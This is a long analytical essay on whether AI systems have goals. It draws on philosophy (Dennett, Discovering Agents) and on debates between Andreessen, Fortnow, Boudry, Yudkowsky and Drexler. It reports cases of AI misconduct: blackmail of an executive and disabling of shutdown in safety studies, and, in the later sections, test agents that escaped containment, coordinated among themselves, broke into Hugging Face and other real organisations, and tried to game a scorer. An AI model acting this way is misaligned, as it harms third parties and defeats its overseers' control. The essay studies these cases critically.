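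The intentional stance is the one to use against a chess computer. A typical position allows many legal moves, but perhaps half a dozen are worth considering, and a player who assumes that the computer wants to win can ignore the rest. The stance is also useful, though less so, for a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "believes" that the room is warm enough. An electrician explaining how to protect a water pump once told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best.

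Successful prediction alone seems far too generous a test for whether a thing has beliefs and desires. Dennett gives the example of a lectern that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but Dennett replies that the beliefs and desires add nothing, because everyone already knew it would do nothing. A toaster is almost as weak a case. Someone could say that it wants brown toast and believes two minutes will be enough, but reading the dial gives the same prediction.

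The opposite worry is that the intentional stance is useful only to people who don't understand the mechanism. An engineer doesn't need it to predict what a thermostat will do. Robert Nozick suggested that Martians who were good enough at physics wouldn't need it for human beings either, because they could track every particle on Wall Street. Dennett answers that such Martians would still miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different finger movements and sounds, all with much the same effect on the market, and a list of particles doesn't show what those orders have in common. People can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it predicts when they do is an objective matter.

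On Dennett's view, having a goal is a matter of degree, and people are higher on the scale than thermostats. A simple thermostat has at most about half a dozen "beliefs", and they are hardly about heat at all, because the same device could be attached to a water tank or a train to regulate the water level or the speed. Dennett then imagines giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel. Each addition makes the device harder to use for another job and makes it more natural to say that it has beliefs about heat and about this room. Its place on the scale depends largely on how many ways it has of finding things out and acting on them. An AI agent with a web browser and a budget is therefore much higher on the scale than a thermostat.

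*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter condition, that saying something has a want should unify facts that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. Saying that it wants food covers all of these and nothing else, which no single chemical explanation does. A thermostat closes one switch for one reason, so a description of the switch covers everything the thermostat does. By this standard, the missile is closer to the thermostat than to the animal, because one formula covers all its turns.

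### Would it act differently?

A third account, from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions had different effects. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would be the same rock if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

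Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it means to with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

against 0.30 if it chooses left. Now suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three times out of four. The figures swap, and a mouse that has learned about the ice should set off to the left in order to end up on the right. A clockwork mouse that always runs right would have looked just as clever on the original ice, but would not change direction on the new ice.

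Surprisingly, an ordinary thermostat fails this test for being an agent. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on as the room gets colder. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it together pass. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the process of training a system by reward as an agent, but generally not the trained system once its weights stop changing. They regard this as an insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

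The table below shows roughly how the three accounts apply to five familiar things. In the last column, every entry except the thermostat's extends the reasoning of *Discovering Agents* to a case not covered in the paper's account of the test.

| | Does it correct errors? (Rosenblueth and colleagues) | Which stance predicts it best? (Dennett) | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? (Kenton and colleagues) |
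|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | No, the feedback is positive | Physical | No |
| Toaster with a timer | No, it never checks the bread | Design | No, but its designers would |
| Thermostat | Yes | Design; the intentional stance adds little | No, but its designers would |
| Homing missile | Yes | Design for an engineer, intentional for a pilot trying to escape | No, but its designers would |
| Chess program | Yes, it reassesses the position after each move | Intentional | Yes, if it searches ahead by the rules and someone gives it the new ones |

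The missile fails the last test for the same reason as the thermostat. If a mechanic connected its fins the wrong way round, it would turn away from the target, and its fixed rule would make it turn away harder. So the missile, which is supposed to prove that machines can have goals, has one by two accounts and lacks one by the third. The pilot still has reason to fear it, because its fins are usually connected correctly, and it can then adjust to the target's movements even though it can't adjust to everything.

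A trained AI model can change its behaviour even though its weights no longer change. For example, it can read a message saying that a command now does something different and then use another command, much as a person can read a notice on a broken lift and take the stairs. Fixed weights are therefore not enough to conclude from the table that a trained model cannot be an agent.

Some philosophers doubt that any such test can be objective. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) examine a measure on which a system pursues a goal to the extent that assuming it pursues that goal predicts what it does. They consider a mouse in a maze where a black hole has replaced the cheese. The mouse ends up in the hole whichever way it goes, so random wandering looks the same as a determined effort to get there. They also ask what the goal is. A mouse that heads for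 cheese may want this piece, any piece, or just an end to its hunger, and all three goals predict the same path through a simple maze.

The second problem affects the missile too, since its goal could be to hit the aircraft or to hit the hottest thing in view. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour until the pilot releases a burning flare. If the missile follows the flare, it was homing on heat all along. Many other descriptions would still fit, such as homing on a source of a certain wavelength. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness only shows how well a formal model fits a system. That objection is weaker than it sounds, because how well a model fits is a fact about the world, as Dennett said of his stances, and knowing which description fits gives a pilot a better chance of survival.

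### The toaster

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, dismisses the whole worry with a comparison. AI has no wants or goals, he writes, "because it's not alive", and it will not come alive "any more than your toaster will". The reasoning behind this is roughly:

1. Animals have motives because billions of years of evolution have prepared them to fight for survival.
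2. AI is mathematics and code, running on computers that people build, own and control.
3. So AI is not alive, and it won't become so.
4. So AI has no goals, and it will not decide to kill anyone.

Step 4 of Andreessen's argument doesn't follow from step 3. A missile has a goal in the narrow sense without being alive. If only living things can have goals, then AI has none by definition, but neither does a missile, which is still dangerous. Andreessen does have a good case against stories in which a computer suddenly develops a grudge, and he is also right to ask the people who tell them what their testable hypothesis is and what would show it to be false.

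The toaster example makes the argument seem stronger than it is. A toaster isn't alive and has no goals, but it lacks goals because it runs on a timer and never checks the result, not because it is lifeless. In Bartha's terms, the argument is missing a prior association between being lifeless and having no goals. A toaster with a camera that kept adjusting the heat until the bread was the right shade of brown would be just as lifeless, but it would have a goal in the narrow sense.

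Fortune (2023) also quotes Andreessen calling AI a "technical development", which in his view only responds to prompts. That description fit most chatbots in 2023 reasonably well, but it fits less well for agents that work for hours on one instruction.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow makes a more careful case in Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025). Fortnow views computing through the Turing machine, an idealised device that follows simple instructions, reads its input and memory, and produces some output. Such a machine has no wants, but its simple instructions can produce behaviour that nobody can understand. Rice's theorem says that no general method can determine, from a program's code, anything interesting about what the program will compute. According to Fortnow, people mistake this complexity for desire because they don't understand it. Fortnow argues that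 any goals an AI system seems to have are a property of its training, and that calling it an agent "substitutes metaphor for mechanism". Fortnow worries more about how people will use AI, and that they will trust it when they shouldn't.

An essay on the site of Communications of the ACM makes a similar point about ordinary language. When a printer keeps printing blank pages, nobody warns that it is driven to consume all available resources. According to the essay, people say that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, "wants" to win only because they lack better words. A network doesn't "want" to recognise a zebra either, since training only adjusts its weights.

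Fortnow is right that being unable to understand a program is no evidence that it has goals. A printer's owner may have no idea why it is printing blank pages, but the printer still has no goal. Yet it is easy to tell the printer from the missile without looking inside either of them. The printer stops if its owner takes away the paper, while the missile changes course if the pilot does. The missile does this through a feedback mechanism, and "it is homing on the engine" is a short and accurate summary of what that mechanism does.

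Readers of Fortnow's post also objected that brains may be carrying out computation too. If a system whose parts follow simple rules can't have goals, then people have none either, since no single neuron wants anything. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the same argument in response to Andreessen's tweet that restricting AI means restricting mathematics. According to Fortune (2024), Amodei asked, "Isn't your brain just math?" and added that by this logic nobody should have been afraid of Hitler.

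This reply works against any argument that an AI system has no goals because it is only code. It doesn't show that AI systems have goals, because toasters obey the laws of physics too. To maintain that AI systems have no goals, someone like Fortnow has to name a difference between brains and computers other than that computers are mechanisms, and the best candidate is that brains evolved.

### Goals and interests

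In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry builds an argument on that difference. He thinks it is an accident of language that people use the word "goal" for both the drives of evolved creatures and the targets of digital systems. The drives are non-negotiable, persist across situations and come with a deep impulse to stay alive. The targets are narrow, depend on context and involve no sense of self.

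Boudry argues that deception requires a stake in the outcome, not consciousness. A moth with deceptive markings on its wings doesn't know that it is deceiving anyone, but its genes have something at stake. If the markings fool predators, there will be more copies of those genes in the next generation. A language model that produces a false statement has no such stake once it is in use, because fooling people does not affect whether it gets copied. In his view, it only appears to deceive, just as a chatbot that declares its love only appears to be in love, and such systems, left alone, will sit there "until the end of time".

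In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador reach a similar conclusion by defining intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal. Intelligence in this sense supplies the means but not the goal. They argue that people confuse it with the drive to dominate because the two went together in the history of violent primates. If humans had descended from orangutans, which live mostly alone, they might not see a link. AI has never gone through natural selection, so it had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and it can serve any goals people give it.

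LeCun and Zador therefore disagree with Andreessen about goals. A system that serves the goals people give it has goals in the narrow sense, and the dispute is only about which ones. Their argument does show that intelligence alone is no reason to expect greed or ambition in a machine. But evolution is only one way a system could come to protect itself. The argument from instrumental convergence is that a system that can plan might also do so because it has a job to finish.

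Boudry also answers this argument in Human Progress, noting that no chess program resists when someone switches it off just before it delivers checkmate, even though it can't win without power. Designers can also make goals conditional from the start, for instance by telling a system to do something only while it is running and always subject to further instructions.

The example of the chess program is true but proves little, because the program represents only the chessboard, not the plug. *Chess bots do not have goals* explains that many different aims would look like "trying to win" when the only possible acts are legal moves, but very few of them would still look like it in the outside world. Training on chess gives a program no reason to acquire one of those few. A reader replied that the worry is about AI that isn't trained on a single narrow domain. An agent that manages servers starts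 and stops programs as part of its job, and it may well represent itself as one of those programs. This difference removes Boudry's reason for confidence, but it doesn't show that such an agent would resist being shut down.

In an exchange in Human Progress's newsletter, one side imagined a drone instructed to find its target and then blow itself up. Such a machine would have a goal but no survival instinct. The other side answered that the drone does preserve itself until it arrives, since it can't complete the mission if it explodes on the way. Both sides are right. An ordinary homing missile doesn't dodge ground fire, because its formula only refers to the line of sight. A drone that could work out the consequences of being shot down would have a reason to dodge, even without a fear of death.

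Boudry's practical advice is also more cautious than the slogan that AI wants nothing would suggest. He grants that a system that merely imitates scheming humans is dangerous enough that nobody should give it unrestricted access to their email and bank account. He would also ban the release of AI that copies itself, because many generations of selection would give it real interests. Readers of his essay still thought his view of AI was out of date. One wrote that AI had been just a chatbot a year or so earlier, that agents now pursued goals for about an hour at a time, and that the attack on Hugging Face involved an agent that had run for longer.

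### Wanting as a way of behaving

Fortnow criticises a view from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. According to the book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 3*, an AI "wants" something if it behaves as though it does, by reliably steering towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when things change. An AI can want things in this sense whether or not it has feelings.

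*The Road to Wanting*, another part of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a progression from things that hardly behave as if they want something to things that plainly do. A rock rolling downhill stops in the first ravine. If it kept changing course to avoid ravines, people would start to say that it wanted to reach the bottom. A thermostat can keep a house between 70 and 74 degrees Fahrenheit in all sorts of weather, but it can't predict, search for alternatives or learn. If its thermometer sticks at 67, it will run the heating forever.

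Animals go further than these machines, though some only slightly. In 1915 the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre described a wasp that drags a cricket to the entrance of its burrow, goes in to inspect, and comes out to fetch the cricket. Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection 40 times in a row, and each time the wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. But in another colony of the same species, a wasp stopped inspecting after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the second wasp more purposeful because it seems to have noticed that its routine wasn't working. A beaver can probably do better still, for example by looking for different twigs when the first ones are rotten.

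They argue that evolution kept moving in this direction because general strategies beat fixed routines. Learning the map lets a driver get anywhere in town, whereas memorising "sharp left at the gas station" only helps with one journey. They expect training to push AI the same way. Developers reward success at difficult tasks, which are full of unforeseen obstacles, and a system that steers around obstacles succeeds more often than one with a fixed routine. So developers will get systems that behave as if they want things, whether or not anyone set out to build them.

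This argument is stronger than the one from the missile because it gives a reason to expect AI systems in particular to have goals. It also answers Fortnow's complaint that apparent goals are only a property of training, since Yudkowsky and Soares say that goals come from training. But it doesn't show that a system that steers well within a task will steer towards one thing across all tasks. The driver with the map can reach any address in town without having a favourite one. Similarly, an AI system might become very good at getting around obstacles and still pursue only the goal in its latest instruction, which is roughly what Boudry expects.

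### What the argument about risk needs

Feelings are the easiest thing to set aside, because the Future of Life Institute and Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that AI has them, and Boudry's argument doesn't depend on AI lacking them. Whether AI has interests of its own, in Boudry's sense of having something to gain, affects whether it would be selfish. But an unselfish system can also do damage if it thoroughly carries out the wrong task.

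The remaining objection, that people give machines their goals, is partly right. A missile chases a pilot because somebody fired it at the pilot, and it is doing what its makers built it to do. This is misuse, meaning harm that a person directs. The fear about advanced AI is usually of misalignment, in which a system causes harm by pursuing something that neither its makers nor its users wanted. The missile example shows that a machine's goal can be dangerous, but not that a machine might end up with a goal nobody chose.

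A flare can divert a heat-seeking missile because the missile's designers wanted one that would hit aircraft but built one that hits heat sources. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draws the same distinction with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess against Garry Kasparov. Its engineers wanted fame and promotion, while the computer searched for good moves. Engineers who give a machine a goal build something they hope will steer in the right direction. They can read a missile's targeting rule and predict how it will respond to a flare, but developers who train a network cannot read what it is steering towards in the same way.

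The argument about risk applies to a system that meets three conditions: it steers reliably towards some outcome, its makers would object to that outcome, and its steering can affect things people care about. A thermostat with a working thermometer meets only the first. A heat-seeking missile near a passenger jet meets all three, but only within a few kilometres and for less than a minute.

Even a system with all of these might not cause a catastrophe. According to an essay for The Roots of Progress, thermostats and self-driving cars have goals, and "it only follows its program" is a weak reply. But the essay questions whether ordinary goals lead to seeking power unless something pushes the system to extremes. To illustrate such an extreme, it uses Bostrom's example of an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, the AI keeps checking its work and gathers resources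 for more checks, because each one makes it slightly more certain that it met its goal.

Whether another check is worth doing depends on what checks cost, as some invented figures show. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that something is wrong with the batch, and that each check halves that chance. The first check is worth 0.5 percent of the value of the job, the second 0.25 percent, and so on. If checks cost nothing, another is always worth doing. If each costs 0.01 percent of the value of the job, the sixth is still worth doing, at about 0.016 percent, but the seventh isn't, at about 0.008 percent. The essay argues that people have every commercial reason to build systems that count costs. A commenter replied that somebody has to put the right costs in, including the cost of side effects, and that a capable system may find something useful but harmful that nobody thought to assign a cost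 to.

We can't learn what an AI system steers towards, or how hard, by comparing it to a toaster or a missile. Researchers have to test the systems themselves. Good behaviour in such tests becomes weaker evidence of their goals as the systems improve, since, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns, a system with the wrong goals may behave well simply because that is useful to it.

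## Engines and agents: what the behaviour of AI systems shows about goals

An engine supplies power and has no destination. The engine of a lorry runs in the same way whether the driver is heading for a hospital or a cliff. Many people think of AI like this, as a supply of intelligence that goes wherever somebody steers it. They can accept that AI is powerful and does damage, which makes their comparison harder to dismiss than Andreessen's toaster. The argument is:

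1. An engine turns fuel into power, and the driver decides where that power takes the vehicle.
2. A model turns computation into intelligence, meaning answers, analysis and plans.
3. So a model has no aims of its own, and the only aims involved are those of the people using it.

Boaz Barak's version is the "intelligence forklift", a machine that can lift far more than a person but goes where its driver takes it.

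In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argues more fully than Boudry that AI doesn't by default have the drives that evolution gave animals, since training selects for doing well on a task and not for survival. Drexler calls the result "responsive agency", meaning that the system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. Copies of a model can pool what they learn without any lasting individual that could want to go on existing. Even huge projects wouldn't need an AI with ambitions, because some models could draft plans, people could choose among the plans, and other models could carry out limited parts of the work and check the results.

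Drexler doesn't conclude that AI is safe. Training favours systems that please people, and giving people what they seem to want has already done much harm on social media. Drexler also grants that AI systems can come to pursue goals or preserve themselves through, among other things, training by reward, imitation of the people whose writing they learn from, and commercial pressure. Drexler calls this "contingent agency" because it results from particular conditions and design choices, not from intelligence itself. This is a large concession, since developers routinely train today's agents by reward and on human writing.

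Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) uses the same engine analogy to argue that the main danger is obedience. It describes current AI systems as "optimization engines" and alignment as the steering. One example is YouTube's recommender, which promoted controversy and misinformation to keep people watching. But the essay also says that these engines pursue the goals people give them "with relentless efficiency", which no ordinary engine does. A lorry's engine can't take a harmful short cut, because it has no goal. Drexler describes a system that acts only when instructed, whereas the Brookings essay describes one that pushes past any obstacle to its goal. Experiments can show which description is closer to how AI systems behave.

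### Answers that contain plans

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an online story with a commentary, objects that a model without aims can still produce something that has them. The model in the story only predicts text. It has no wants and no memory from one question to the next. Its owner asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by the next day, and it suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, it writes a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each one, and runs the code.

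That program is a simple agent, with a goal and a loop that acts on that goal. The model wrote it because training had made the model good at answering questions, and running an agent is a good answer to this question.

The owner reads the program and decides not to run it. The story then describes what might have happened if the program had run. The code might have crashed or placed a dozen orders, or copies of the model might have kept improving it until it grew into a vast system devoted to paperclips. This last outcome would require many steps to succeed, and a story can't show that they would.

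But the program alone shows a relevant difference between engines and models. An engine's output is turning force, which doesn't specify where to go. A model's output can be a plan, which has intermediate goals, such as getting a password or finding some money. The person who asked for the result may never have thought of these. So the task can supply one goal, and the method can add others. The owner in the story could still refuse to run the code, but people who run a model as an agent have usually given up that check, because the agent runs the code it writes.

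### How hard models try

A model that does badly at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two by first testing the abilities that a task requires and then setting the whole task. By goal-directedness they mean, roughly, how far the model gets from random performance towards what it could achieve by making full use of those abilities. In an invented example, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from a pile of blocks. Stacking at random gives 40 centimetres, and full use of the abilities it showed in the separate tests would give 100. If the model reaches 85, it has covered 45 of the 60 centimetres in between, or 75 percent.

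Most of the models tested from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were not fully goal-directed on the four main tasks. Prompts that urged them to try harder made only a moderate difference. These results count against the "relentless efficiency" in the Brookings essay, at least for models of early 2025. They don't fit the comparison to a simple engine very well either, since the prompts should then have worked like an accelerator and had more effect.

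*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* varied an agent's surroundings and examined its internal activity for information about the goal. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with tasks that required it to achieve something else first. But irrelevant cues that looked like goals also affected its behaviour. This is similar to a missile following a flare, a mistake an engine can't make because it has no target.

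### Blackmail and shutdown

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models in situations where they could achieve a goal only by causing harm. In the best-known scenario, a model handled email for a fictional company and had instructions to advance American industrial competitiveness. It then found messages showing that another system was about to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 percent.

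These figures don't show how often models would blackmail anyone in ordinary use, because the researchers had deliberately closed off the harmless options. They found that when ethical means were available, models preferred them. The scenario was also contrived enough to look like a test, but Claude Opus 4 wasn't just playing along with an obvious fiction. In a version where it had to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in fewer than 7 percent of those where it concluded that it wasn't.

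Nobody would expect an engine to resist replacement, but Drexler's essay allows that an AI system might do so by imitating human writing. Anthropic came to a similar explanation. Steen, Le and colleagues, in a follow-up study for the company, write that the cause of the failures was not clear at first. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company now blames internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and says that newer models no longer behave this way. If so, the behaviour was contingent in Drexler's sense, and further training could remove it. But the executive would have received the same threat whether the model had a motive of its own or had picked one up from stories.

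In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found a more ordinary explanation for another apparent case of self-preservation. Palisade Research, a non-profit, had given models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models disabled the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda read the reasoning Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote as it worked, and found that the model treated finishing the problems as its main job. When they added an instruction that allowing the shutdown took priority, Gemini and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini all stopped resisting.

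This is evidence against a survival instinct, and it shows that clear instructions can work. It also shows why they are needed, because the models removed an obstacle to finishing the job. The argument from instrumental convergence predicts this behaviour, which here took a mild form that one extra instruction could prevent.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, warn against reading too much into experiments like these. They compare research on AI "scheming" (secretly pursuing the wrong goals) with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe once signed "water" and then "bird" near a swan, and some people took this as a new name for swans. Sceptics pointed out that she could have been naming the water and the bird separately. Summerfield and colleagues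 argue that researchers in both fields attribute human traits too freely, rely too much on anecdotes and use too little theory. They also object to weak controls and to wording that assumes a mind. The DeepMind study holds up well against this criticism because the researchers changed one instruction and observed what happened. A single blackmail note is weaker evidence because, like the story about Washoe, it is an anecdote.

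### The attack on Hugging Face

The events of July 2026 began with a test, but nobody staged them. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could break into software, using 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to obtain a secret string, the "flag", by exploiting one particular flaw in a program. OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards on its released models to find the limits of what the models being tested could do. It gave the agents no direct internet access and meant each to work alone.

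The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three work for METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, and they spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of agents' work. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

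Many of the tasks were impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident. The agents used a message board they had improvised on an internal system, where agents in training had been leaving each other notes since May. OpenAI's security team closed one loophole in early July and rebuilt the system, which wiped the board, but the people in charge of the response didn't know about the board or understand its importance.

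By 8 July, agents taking the test had set up a new board. About 1,200 of them used it over the next five days, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. They also reached the internet, and about 700 of the 1,200 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that these agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

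Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the intrusion public on 16 July. The company had detected it but did not know whose AI was responsible, and it found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI's security team noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It described them as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and said they had broken in to get the test solutions.

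Later investigations found that the agents went to Hugging Face largely for clues about how to fool the scorer. They had worked out how to produce correct flags within hours of setting up the board. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and concluded that the scoring would check whether they had used the intended flaw. Wijk and colleagues examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 in gaining access that might be useful more generally, and 21 in helping other agents. An AI system sorted the reasons, and the investigators had no time to check its work in detail.

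The agents were wrong about the scoring. OpenAI's version didn't check how they had obtained the flag, so they could have passed by submitting the one they already had, and the attack did not improve their scores.

They also did not mistake it for part of the test. Their instructions allowed them to use only the intended flaw, and agents often wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds before carrying on. One gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it". A few refused to take part. One agent vetoed a proposal to email a real researcher and ask for access to a dataset, saying this would be social engineering, and the proposing agent dropped the idea. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that alerted a human, and only three to six that considered it.

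Some agents ran experiments that would probably make their own attempts fail, so that others could learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised cooperation grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together. It also found that, during one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly looked for hidden files and tested the limits of their environment, and that training reinforced this behaviour.

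Words like "refused" and "gave up" describe what the agents wrote and did, and Summerfield and colleagues would rightly object to reading much more into them. The numbers are better evidence than the quotations, which AI systems selected from millions of words. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of this reading. It had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

### Other companies look at their records

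OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, in six of 141,006 runs. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open. Anthropic saw no evidence that any model was "pursuing a goal of its own" and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

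In September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic revised that judgement and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. The case that worried it most involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. The model had repeatedly written that the internet around it was simulated. Researchers restarted the model from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real had little effect on what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

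Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised it. In the original runs it had recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Summerfield and colleagues call for controls of this kind, which here revealed a difference between the models that was not apparent from their own explanations. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", but still finds no goals beyond the assigned task.

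More cases followed. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) describes one at Meta, and the software developer Simon Willison keeps a running list. According to Willison (2026), Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May and stopped each time when it found that the target was real. At the UK AI Security Institute, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 of 122 attempts at two challenges. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given those agents internet access. Wikipedia's parent organisation found edits by stray OpenAI agents, and Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department.

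The models differed most in what they did when a target appeared to be real:

| Model | How it reached real systems | What it did when they appeared to be real |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research model | Got out of a closed test | Most agents carried on, and a few refused |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The test was open to the internet by mistake | Carried on, assuming that the company was part of the exercise |
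| Claude Mythos 5 | The same mistake | Reasoned that it was in a simulation, and carried on |
| Anthropic's internal research model | The same mistake | Stopped, although it carried on in most of the later re-runs |
| Google's Gemini | A test run by Irregular | Stopped in all three cases |

### What the comparisons would have predicted

Someone at OpenAI who thought of the models as engines at the start of July would have looked for their aims in OpenAI's instructions, and that would have been partly right. The agents were trying to pass a test because OpenAI had set them one, and most of what they did served that end, however indirectly. Steering also made a big difference. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

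But OpenAI's instructions also said how to pass, and the agents treated that part as an obstacle. Some agents also took directions from one another. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one continued. An engine supplies the power and its driver supplies the direction, but here some of the direction came from other copies of the machine.

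The gun comparison would have drawn attention to whoever was going to pull the trigger. OpenAI started the runs, reduced the safeguards and told the models to attack something, but nobody there told them to attack Hugging Face. The agents found that target themselves. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Whether OpenAI is legally liable is a separate question.

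Fire would have been a useful guide to the speed of events. On 11 July the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent. Early the next day many of the runs ended at once, probably because something outside them shut them down. Activity fell sharply, as a fire does when it runs out of fuel, before Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out. The comparison with fire would also have suggested more barriers, but when OpenAI closed one loophole, the agents found others within days. Fire spreads to whatever is nearby, whereas the agents chose Hugging Face because it might hold information they wanted. The calculation about 20 possible ways out assumed a system that searches, and these agents did search and shared what they found.

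The missile comparison explains both this persistence and the mistake about scoring. A heat-seeking missile pursues heat instead of aircraft, and the agents similarly pursued a pass instead of the skill OpenAI wanted to measure. They then acted on a wrong idea of what a pass required, which is a more complex mistake than a missile following a flare. Someone thinking of missiles would have asked in advance exactly what the models were pursuing, and what they would do if they couldn't get it by permitted means.

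A missile, however, follows a fixed rule and doesn't turn away when its target is an airliner, whereas Gemini stopped when its targets turned out to be real. This restraint varies between models. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, against roughly 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the rates may not carry over to real systems. Still, the models faced the same task in the same environment, so the difference must come from the models themselves. Changing a lorry's engine, by contrast, may change how fast it goes but shouldn't change whether it stays on the road.

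## Jet engines and cars: whether AI can be made safe by testing and repair

Engines also appear in the debate as dangerous machines that people learned to make safe. The best-known comparison comes from Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist. In a Facebook post that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, LeCun wrote that a robot takeover would require a whole series of stupid engineering mistakes, and compared it to building a car with no safety belts, no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off.

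In 2023 LeCun wrote that worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI was like worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. In the interview in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he said that people who expect a superintelligent system to escape as soon as someone turns it on are imagining the equivalent of engineers building the first transatlantic jet and putting a thousand people on board without testing it.

These comparisons support different claims. The turbojet of 1920 supports the claim that it is too early to worry about a machine nobody has designed. The later history of airliners supports the claim that safety comes from decades of refinement. The car without brakes and the untested jet support the claim that nobody would build or use the unsafe version. LeCun could be wrong that it is too early to worry and still be right that safety comes from refinement.

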